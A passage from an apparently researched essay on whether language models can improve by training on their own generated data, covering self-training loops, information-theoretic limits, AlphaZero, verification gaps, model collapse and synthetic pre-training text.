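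Some readers welcomed the result for safety reasons. One commenter argued that because the model learns from text, people can read a batch of training data before using it and see roughly how the model will change. The commenter expected few sudden jumps in ability from a single round, and treated the combined effect of many rounds as a separate question that researchers could study in existing models.

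### Filters and new information

Several months before Huang and colleagues released their paper, two LessWrong users discussed how far such loops could go. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) imagined a model that writes short stories, trains on the best ones and repeats the process. harsimony argued that the filter limits how good the stories can get, because once it cannot distinguish a very good story from an excellent one, further rounds cannot push the model towards excellence. If people do the filtering, the model is limited by their judgement.

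Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the filter often mattered little. He preferred to ask, "where is new information coming from?" In the board game Go, the rules contain everything a player needs, so a program that knows them can turn more computing power into stronger play by continuing to play and search. Gwern said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had no real filter and that researchers had found no ceiling for the method, provided the model grew with the compute. He thought a programming model might be able to do something similar by inventing problems for itself and learning to predict what code does when it runs.

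A model could not deduce the gender of a French noun, however long it reasoned, if its original training had contained no hint of it. In an OpenAI experiment, training on French translations written by a large version of GPT-3 nonetheless greatly improved a smaller version. A few simple sentences contain very little information about French, so Gwern concluded that the smaller model had already learned the language and that the examples showed it which task the prompt called for.

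Gwern grouped retraining on majority votes with the French experiment. A vote can strengthen a model's better existing tendencies, but he called this "a trick that only works once". He allowed that a few more rounds might tidy up the result.

Huang and colleagues later published figures that allow a rough check. A second round can teach the model something only if voting still gives better answers than a single attempt. On GSM8K, voting added 17.9 percentage points before training and 8.6 afterwards. The advantage fell from 3.6 points to 1.4 on OpenBookQA and from 2.8 to 0.6 on ANLI-A3, but only from 7.6 to 6.8 on DROP. A second round could therefore still have taught the model something, though usually much less than the first. These figures support Gwern's expectation of a quick decline better than they support a literal reading of "once".

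Huang and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers had to be sampled more randomly to get the most from voting. They thought this was because its answers had become less varied. Voting depends on varied attempts, so the loss of variety would be another reason for later rounds to produce smaller gains.

harsimony responded that an opponent in a game is a kind of filter. A beginner who always plays against random moves soon wins every game and stops learning, and one who always faces a champion loses every game and also learns nothing from the results. Playing against oneself keeps the opponent at a useful level. Gwern answered that this depends on the learning method. A program that looks only at wins and losses would learn nothing from a champion, but one that copies the champion's moves would get about 80 good examples from every game.

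Their disagreement was partly about words, since a checker can also be a source of information. The answer key in *STaR* filtered the model's attempts and also supplied answers that the model might not have known. A vote filters attempts without adding outside facts. The two writers agreed that a model of fixed size will eventually level off, even when it plays against itself.

### The December prediction

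By December, opinions differed on what repeated rounds of training would do. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, described the loop in *STaR* as repeatable, with each improved model writing better training data that would lead to further improvement. It did not discuss how large the later gains would be.

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a LessWrong post from the same month, discussed repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output. Its author saw no reason why a developer could not do this, but guessed, with 65% confidence, that each round would generally improve the model less than the one before. The author added that there could be clever ways around these diminishing returns.

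The post based its wider analysis on a simple model of self-improvement, in which each unit of intelligence a system gains allows it to gain k more. If k is greater than 1, each gain is larger than the last and growth is explosive. If k equals 1, the gains stay the same size and growth is steady. If k is less than 1, the gains shrink and the total approaches a limit of the first gain divided by 1 − k. For example, if the first round adds 8 points and k is 0.5, later rounds add 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the total approaches 16.

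The author thought k was probably below 1 for progress through scale alone, because under the known scaling laws each equal step in performance takes more compute and data than the last. Repeated fine-tuning seemed a good way to study self-improvement in general, since it was one of the simplest forms and researchers could run it on models that posed no danger.

Diminishing returns do not by themselves imply an early limit. If each round's gain were 0.9 times the previous one's (k = 0.9), the total gain would be ten times the first round's. If the gains shrank more slowly still, the total might have no limit. The prediction therefore did not determine how much a data loop could achieve.

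The author knew of no research that measured the gain from each round. In March, Zelikman and colleagues had already plotted accuracy after every round, but only for addition and with an answer key. Singh and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2 a year later fit the prediction, since the third round added less than one percentage point.

### Short timelines without generated data

In the LessWrong thread on Huang and colleagues' paper, the reader who attributed the result to greater consistency concluded that it implied "slightly shorter timelines" to AGI, and much shorter ones if most of the data shortage was in fine-tuning. The same reader thought compute had also become less of an obstacle, because a smaller model could now match a much larger one.

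This is the reverse of the claim's fifth step, in which compute becomes the limiting input. It also overlooked where the smaller model's training data came from. Huang and colleagues had distilled the 540-billion-weight PaLM into a 62-billion-weight version, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.7% to 57.4%. That was slightly above the larger model's 56.5% before its own fine-tuning, but someone had to build the larger model first.

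Two of the most detailed arguments for short timelines that autumn did not depend on generated data. The first, an essay entered for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, gave a median date of about 2030 for AGI, which its author defined as AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if people misused it or its goals differed from theirs. The essay's main evidence was how much simple models could already do, how many easy improvements researchers still seemed to be finding, and how quickly companies were buying chips. The author was more than 90% confident that existing hardware was enough for AGI, given the right software.

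That essay did discuss the shortage of text. Its author expected the Chinchilla result to attract many researchers to the problem, and predicted that by the end of 2023 practically all new leading models would use some technique to address it. The possible solutions included training on video, getting more from each text, having models partly supervise themselves, and paying for more data. None of them was essential to the forecast. The author learned of the paper by Huang and colleagues only after publishing the essay, and added a footnote about it as an example of the expected progress. Elsewhere in the essay, the author imagined a model trained on 1,000 times as much text as Chinchilla, and explicitly set aside where the text would come from.

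The second essay gave about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. It proposed that the ability of a brain or artificial network depends mainly on the total compute used in learning, which is the number of calculations per step multiplied by the number of steps. The author estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁵ operations by age 30, about 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, and expected the largest AI projects to pass the brain's total between 2026 and 2032.

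In this second forecast, compute was the limiting input from the start. The rule assumed that developers would increase data roughly in proportion to model size. The author considered three main ways the forecast might fail: chips might stop improving, the human brain might have some special design, or companies might prefer narrower systems. A shortage of training data was not among them. Both forecasts needed the data supply to keep up with compute, but neither depended on models to produce that data.

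## How computation can produce data worth learning from

The text a language model writes depends only on its weights, its prompt and some random numbers, so it seems the model cannot learn anything from that text that it does not already contain. A theorem from information theory makes this objection precise and shows its limits.

### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, so its position amounts to three bits. A note that narrows the search to the four boxes on the left carries one bit. Someone who has read only the note can write pages of commentary on it, but those pages can carry at most one bit about where the prize is.

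Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the general rule, known as the data processing inequality. It applies to a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let X be some fact about the world, Y a language model's training text, and Z the text that the model writes. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y. Random sampling does not give Z any information about X beyond what Y contains, because the random numbers are unrelated to X. Taking a vote among the model's answers does not add any either, nor does having another model trained on the same text judge them.

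The inequality no longer applies once something else that depends on X enters the process, such as an answer key, a laboratory measurement or a user's private document. The new text can then contain more information about X than the original training text.

The inequality also does not measure how much work it takes to use the information. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, so in the theorem's sense it contains all the information about its factors, but finding them (89 and 97) still takes a search. A table of factored numbers therefore contains no more information than a list of the same numbers unfactored, but a student who cannot do the search will learn more from the table.

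### Learners with limited compute

Gwern builds on this point in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, replying that getting everything possible out of a dataset would take more computation than anyone has, so what a learner gains depends on compute as well as information. A slow search can work out consequences of what is already known, and a model trained on the results can reproduce them quickly. Researchers call this amortisation, because the developer runs the search once and stores the benefit in the model's weights.

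The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but no computer can follow every line of play to its end. Stockfish, a leading chess program, instead searches millions of positions a second. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in 10 million games, which gave 15 billion data points. They then trained a neural network of the kind used in language models to predict these evaluations. The network does not search, yet it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Gwern argues that game records produced by Stockfish contain no information beyond the rules of chess, so a network trained on them stores computation. Some of that computation is lost in training, and the network did not copy Stockfish's play perfectly.

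*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the standard theory handles such cases badly. One of the theory's measures, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A short program containing the rules of chess and a training algorithm can output a superhuman chess network, so by this measure the network contains very little information. The measure assumes an observer with unlimited compute, who could rerun the program at will.

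Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited compute can extract from data, excluding random noise. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules about neighbouring cells on a grid produce shapes that travel and collide. An observer with unlimited compute could simulate every cell exactly, but one with less does better by learning which shapes exist and how they behave. The rules don't mention these shapes, so running the rules creates something to learn. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure helps with any particular task.

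Zenil and colleagues are sceptical that language models can improve themselves without limit, but they accept that different ways of searching make different parts of the same information usable. They object that self-improvement needs a criterion for which changes count as improvements. A model trained to reproduce its own output exactly would end where it started. If the same family of models proposes the answers, sets the target and judges the result, a rising score may only reflect growing agreement within that family. They add that checking matters more when answers are easy to generate, because someone or something has to sort through far more of them. Both sides can therefore accept the inequality and still disagree about how many fields have a criterion good enough to sustain a loop.

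### AlphaZero

In board games, the rules supply the criterion. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero with random weights and gave it no human games. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Training repeats four stages:

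1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions and have had few simulations so far.
2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, from which the program draws its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
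4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z, and later games use the updated network.

The quantity that training minimises is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when p matches π. The third, where θ is the network's weights and c is a constant, discourages large weights.

The search probabilities π tend to be better than the network's own probabilities p because the search looks ahead and averages many of the network's estimates, which tends to cancel individual errors. Any remaining errors are still checked against the game's outcome z, which comes from the rules rather than the network.

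AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, with one minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, although the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware. The same algorithm, trained separately on shogi (Japanese chess), beat the champion program Elmo 90 games to 8, with two draws.

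The team used 5,000 chips to play the training games and 64 chips of a newer type to train the network, so most of the chips were generating data. Playing more games could keep improving the network because the program had an exact simulator of the game, and every finished game had a definite result. A language model that gives medical advice has no comparable simulator of a patient.

### Sources of improvement in language models

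Loops for language models combine several sources of improvement. Some bring in information from outside, and others only add computation.

An outside check, such as an answer key or a set of tests for a program, adds only a little information. Gwern points out that a person who picks one sample out of 1,024 adds at most about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The model supplies nearly all the content of a worked solution, which may run to thousands of words, and the check identifies which attempt to keep.

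Training a model on its own best samples can improve it without any outside information, provided it ranks those samples better than chance. Gwern describes training on the best of n samples as making one model about as capable as a group of n copies. Similarly, a model can reason at length, trying several approaches to a problem, and training on the successful attempt makes later attempts more direct, as happens when developers train reasoning models with RL.

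Tools such as calculators and chess engines perform computation that the model could not do reliably, while search engines and laboratory instruments supply facts. Gwern adds the case of a model that writes a summary with access to someone's private documents. A later model trained on that summary can learn information that its developers could not have obtained otherwise.

Taking the majority of a model's answers adds no outside information. Suppose a model answers a two-way question correctly 60% of the time, and a program takes the majority of three independent answers. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time. With 101 answers, these figures become about 98% and 2%.

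Training on the winning answers extends the effect over further rounds. If the model learned to match the vote of three exactly, a second vote would raise the 64.8% to 71.6% and lower the 35.2% to 28.4%. Enough rounds would make the model always right on the first kind of question and always wrong on the second, so its final accuracy would equal the share of questions it initially got right more than half the time. PaLM's accuracy rose in the 2022 voting experiment because most of the questions were of the first kind.

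In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this type for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-weight model. One part of the system wrote mathematics questions, another answered them, and the most common answer was treated as correct. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and began to decline in the ninth. To measure how much each round added, the researchers fitted a small model to the previous round's data and tested how much worse it predicted the new data. By the third round the difference had fallen to zero.

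Better methods can limit the damage from wrong votes. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own problems and answers, and a teacher version of the model uses each answer as a reference while guiding a student version. The student does not train on the answer directly, so a wrong one has less influence. The method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated data. According to the paper, however, it can only amplify knowledge the model already has, and errors the model makes consistently still enter training.

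### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can usefully check its own work if it is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a measurement, the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

J is the average score, f is the model that writes the answers, and g is the model that checks them. If 50% of a model's answers are right, and 60% of those it approves are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had models judge every one. The table shows results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2 model, each checking its own answers.

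| Task | Model size (weights) | Right before filtering | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia, a model that lacks a fact has little basis for judging an answer that depends on it, so the gap is close to zero at both sizes. A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, the model has to be able to carry out the check. Song and colleagues suspect that pre-training included many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked sudoku.

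On mathematics, almost no method of checking produced a gap for several of the weakest models. Song and colleagues found that among stronger models, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute under some methods. Larger training runs may therefore produce models that are better sources of data. When the team varied the writer and the checker separately, a stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because its errors are harder to detect.

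Training on approved answers also shrinks the gap. When Song and colleagues repeated the training on school-level mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models became more reliable but lost some rarer correct answers. Part of the first round's apparent gain came from models learning to write answers in the format that the scoring program required.

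### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) offers an explanation of how a model can hold knowledge that its ordinary answers do not show. A program can easily calculate the probability that a model gives to any one answer, but finding the most probable answer is much harder because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A, there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and misses the most likely answer.

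Sharpening trains a model to give more probability to the answers it scores highest. In the simplest version, the score is the answer's probability. Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, kept the most probable one and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved by 19% over its original token-by-token accuracy on competition mathematics, but by less than 2% on school-level word problems. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

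Sharpening makes a model more accurate only where its highest-scoring answers are also good ones. In tests without training, drawing more samples usually stopped helping after 10 or 20 and sometimes made the chosen answers worse. Some models' probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. In other cases, the highest-scoring answers were short because each additional token lowers an answer's probability, and they left out the reasoning that would have led to the right result.

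The theory also predicts how many samples it takes to find rare answers. If the best answer to a question has probability q, a program needs 1/q samples on average to draw it once. Huang, Block and colleagues call the average of 1/q over all questions the coverage coefficient. Hard questions account for most of it. If half the questions need two samples and half need 1,000, the average is 501. They proved that, for any method that only draws answers from the original model and reads their probabilities, the number of samples required for sharpening grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient in the worst case. Methods that deliberately explore unlikely answers can avoid this limit, though the proof of this covers only models with a suitable mathematical structure.

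### The price of a right answer

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. A model with 100 billion weights therefore uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on an attempt of 10,000 tokens. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each solved problem takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on average, and a million solved problems take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the compute that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

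The million solutions contain 10 billion tokens, and training on them once takes only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.3% of what it took to find them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* points out that checking the attempts and evaluating the trained model also take resources in each round. If half the attempts succeeded, generation would take only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the model would have less to learn from problems it could already solve so often. As the model improves, each solution takes less compute to find. If the success rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, each solution takes a tenth as much compute.

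That calculation assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The less often the model succeeds, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If it succeeds 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts yield 100 right answers and 45 accepted wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the same number of attempts yields 10 right answers and about 50 accepted wrong ones, so only 17% are right.

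A second checker whose mistakes were independent of the first's would cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 0.25%. At a 1% success rate, about 80% of the accepted answers would then be right. Song and colleagues saw a smaller benefit from combining checks in practice. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, two checking methods gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 percentage points separately and 7.7 together. Checks by the same model can miss the same errors, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

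Compute can therefore produce answers that a model rarely reaches, but as the model's success rate falls, each right answer takes more compute and the checker must be more accurate. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the same 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would yield a million right solutions mixed with about 50 million wrong ones. For 90% of the kept solutions to be right, the checker could accept no more than about one in 9,000 wrong answers.

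## Pre-training on generated text: degradation and gains

Most pre-training text, such as encyclopedia articles, film reviews and forum posts, has no right answer that a program could check. Developers who generate such text therefore train on it with no check or only a rough filter. Some researchers have trained models on the raw output of earlier models and found that quality declines. Others have used models to rewrite human-written pages, and training on a mix of these rewrites and ordinary web text often improves results.

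### How model collapse works

Model collapse begins when rare words drop out of generated text by chance. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 words of text in which a rare word appears once, so it gives that word a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the model then writes 1,000 words to train its successor, the rare word will be missing with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A successor that copies the frequencies in this sample gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. A word that appeared ten times in the original text has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of disappearing in the first round.

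*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, 2024) calls the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. In the word-counting example, only one word eventually remains, and each word's chance of being that word equals its share of the original text.

Two other kinds of error add to this sampling error. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to measurements with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best weights. Each model's errors carry over to the next model through the data it generates.

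Collapse can be very slow. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Position* that in this simple setting, complete collapse would take trillions of rounds with as much text as the public web. But by the same calculation, rare material can disappear much sooner, and a fact that the text states only once can be lost in the first round.

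Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a 64-token continuation of every 64-token passage, then trained the next model on the resulting text, and repeated this for up to nine generations. The initial fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

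When the team kept none of the original articles, later models did worse than the first but much better than the model before fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the paper, say that perplexity rose at first and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. The generated text still deteriorated badly in places. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

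The team's method of generating text probably made the narrowing worse. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so is less likely than ordinary random sampling to produce unusual text. They also fine-tuned an existing model instead of pre-training one from scratch, and did not select among its outputs.

### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers do not delete their old data when they train a new model. They pre-trained small models on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a dataset of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one version of the experiment and were added to them in the other. The table shows the loss on test stories, where lower is better.

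| Model | First model | Fourth, old data kept | Fourth, old data replaced | Tenth, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, favouring likely tokens when writing | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 42 million weights | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

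The models that kept the old data also trained on four times as much text by the fourth round. To isolate the effect of quantity, the team trained one series of GPT-2 models on equally large datasets with no original stories. The loss still rose to 2.18, so more text alone did not prevent the decline.

The slight improvement with accumulated data is weaker evidence that generated text adds something useful. In a test with a fifth of the stories, one pass over the accumulated data in the fourth round gave a loss of 2.28, while three passes over the original stories alone gave 1.99. The "real" data, TinyStories, is also unusual because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it.

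Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each round, the current model labels T examples, and random noise with variance σ² affects the labels. With d inputs, the expected error after n rounds is:

- old data replaced: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- old data kept: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

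When the data accumulates, round i supplies a fraction 1/i of the examples, so its noise has only 1/i of the effect on the weights. Squaring this gives the 1/i² in the sum, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its initial value if each dataset replaces the last, but only about 1.63 times if the old data is kept. Even with the old data kept, later rounds in this model never improve on the first.

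The limit does not hold in every case. In an experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when the old data was kept, and details such as glasses became less common. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

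### Small shares of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that mixing real and synthetic data can still cause a problem. They also analysed linear regression, but with a fixed share of synthetic examples and a total that could grow without limit. For large datasets, the error is approximately:

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the synthetic data differs from the real data. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. Even a 1% synthetic share eventually stops further data from helping, which is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by collapse.

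The lower limit on the error is proportional to the square of the share p, so it is tiny when p is small. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a 1% share adds 0.0001 to the error, and the first term falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per model weight. A 10% share adds 0.01, which the first term reaches at 100 examples per weight.

The team also trained GPT-2 models on simple children's stories. Even moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expected performance to level off eventually, but had not shown this for language models. When they trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones until the dataset exceeded about 30 billion tokens, then did worse.

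### Assumptions behind the dispute

The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing over successive rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean an error that stops falling as the dataset grows. A model's error can stay below an upper limit and still not fall as data is added. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising.

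The comparison with real data also matters. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a mixed dataset is as good as an equally large real one. A developer who has run out of human-written text faces a different choice, between adding synthetic data and adding nothing. The fuller version of their formula gives an answer for regression. Take ten real examples per weight, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1, which they describe as high-quality synthetic data:

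- With only the real examples, the error is 0.111.
- Adding half as many synthetic examples lowers it to 0.084.
- Adding the same number of real examples would lower it to 0.071.
- Adding nine times as many synthetic examples as real ones gives 0.091.

With poor synthetic data (c² = 1), adding half as many synthetic examples raises the error to 0.198. So generated data can be worth using even when it is worse than real data, if it is close enough to real data and does not make up too much of the mixture.

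Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that developers still have the original data. That is mostly realistic, though Gwern notes in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that OpenAI says it has deleted GPT-3's original training data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the mismatch between synthetic data and reality stays fixed, but careful selection might reduce it.

By 2026, theorists were also studying networks of models that learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that a model can avoid collapse even if it trains entirely on synthetic data, as long as everything it learns from traces back to stable sources, and that collapse spreads from models without such a source.

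This makes a sudden breakdown of the data loop unlikely if developers keep their human-written text. The gradual disappearance of rare facts and styles is harder to rule out. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of it to happen but cannot say how much. It may barely change the average loss, because rare material contributes little to the average.

### Rewritten web pages and synthetic textbooks

Developers can avoid much of this narrowing by having the model rewrite human-written pages. Each page supplies the subject and most of the facts, so the variety of the new text depends less on what the model tends to write by itself.

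Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran the most systematic test of such text. The team, most of them at Meta, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to produce three kinds of text:

- web pages rewritten in clear, well-structured English, similar to Wikipedia's
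- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
- new textbook chapters, with only keywords or outlines taken from web pages

They mixed each kind with ordinary web text and measured the loss on other English text. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web text. But with one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets.

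The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, whereas developers normally remove much of the worst material before training. Kang and colleagues liken rewriting in clear English to aggressive filtering, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning the text, which developers can also do without generating anything. The team didn't test how much of the advantage remains over well-filtered text.

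In a finer search, with up to 1 billion weights and 50 billion tokens, the best share of text rewritten for clarity was about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. At a 30% share, generated text adds only about 43% to the human-written text. If demand for text doubles every year, that delays a shortage by about six months. Kang and colleagues found that a 67% share of rewritten text worked about as well as 30% in their tests of larger datasets, though slightly worse in larger models. A 67% share would triple the amount of text and delay a shortage by about a year and a half.

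Microsoft's Phi models popularized training on textbook-style data. Its supporters expect clear explanations and exercises to teach more per token than ordinary web pages. Kang and colleagues report that the Phi-4 team found such data especially useful for reasoning in long training runs, but acknowledged that it could weaken a model's grasp of facts and make the model more likely to invent them.

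In the Meta experiments, synthetic textbooks did much worse than rewritten pages. Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. In a model with 1 billion weights, a mix containing one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mix containing two-thirds remained worse. The best share of textbooks in small runs was below 5%. These tests measured how well models predicted general text and left out mathematics and code, so they provide little evidence about the reasoning skills that the Phi developers used textbooks to teach.

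The way text is generated makes a large difference to how well models trained on it perform. *BeyondWeb* (2025) compares its own synthetic dataset with Nemotron-Synth, the strongest synthetic alternative it tested. Models trained on the BeyondWeb dataset had higher average accuracy on 14 tasks, by 3.1 percentage points at 1 billion weights, 2.0 points at 3 billion, and 2.6 points at 8 billion. Both datasets were synthetic, so these figures do not measure the advantage of generated text over human-written text.

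Yang (2026), in a doctoral defence at Stanford University, presented a method for covering a small collection of documents more thoroughly. A model lists the people, things and ideas in each document and writes about how they relate to one another. Yang applied the method to 265 specialised books and articles, which contained about 1.8 million tokens. After training on the generated text, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights answered 56.2% of questions about the documents from memory, up from 39.5%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could consult the documents. Training therefore gave most of the benefit of consulting the documents, though the facts came from the people who wrote them.

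### Gains without a stronger teacher

In the study by Kang and colleagues, the model that wrote the text was larger than any of the models trained on it. Part of the gain may therefore have been distillation from the larger model, whereas a data loop works only if a model benefits from text written by itself or by a comparable model.

In small-scale Stanford experiments on pre-training with unlimited compute, a new model outperformed the equally large model that had written its extra text. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, tested the idea with a much more capable model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They had it rewrite documents and then trained it on the results.

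Training on up to 840 million tokens of rewritten articles and stories raised accuracy on questions about them by 16.6 percentage points. Repeating the original text for the same number of tokens raised it by at most 3.5 points. Accuracy kept rising through hundreds of versions of each document, but roughly with the logarithm of the number of versions, so each further gain of the same size took many more tokens than the last.

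The method largely failed on anatomy questions. Training on a rewritten anatomy textbook added at most 3.0 points, compared with 1.5 points for the original. Letting the model look up passages in the textbook added 12.6 points, so the book contained useful information that the model had not learned from training. Kotha and colleagues suggest that the method worked better on the stories because people had written the story questions specifically about those documents.

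Yang also described synthetic bootstrapped pre-training, which applies the idea to pre-training from scratch and uses no stronger model to write text. It has four steps:

1. Developers pre-train a model on a fixed collection of real documents.
2. A separate program finds pairs of related documents, such as a novel and an analysis of it.
3. The developers fine-tune the model to write one document of a pair when given the other, then use it to write new documents based on the whole collection.
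4. They pre-train a new model on the real and generated documents together.

Ordinary pre-training mostly teaches a model how the words within a document relate to one another. The pairs add information about how documents relate, which was already in the collection but largely unused by ordinary pre-training. In one of Yang's examples, the model was given a forum request for good coffee houses in San Diego and wrote a review of the city's cafés and an essay about espresso machines.

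Yang compared three models trained with equal compute. One repeated a fixed collection of text, one added generated documents to that collection, and one had unlimited new real text. The model that repeated text levelled off, while the one with generated documents kept improving and achieved about 40% of the gain from unlimited real text. The comparison didn't count the compute used to generate the documents, so that model used more compute in total than the one that repeated text. The result is some of the more direct evidence from pre-training that compute can become data. It suggests that generated text can partly substitute for human text, although it covers only one round of generation.

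### Whether better models write better training text

A data loop can keep going only if each improved model writes more useful text than its predecessor. Otherwise a second round achieves little more than generating extra text in the first round would. Two teams have tested this for rewritten pages, and both found that the benefit of using a better model to rewrite them soon shrinks.

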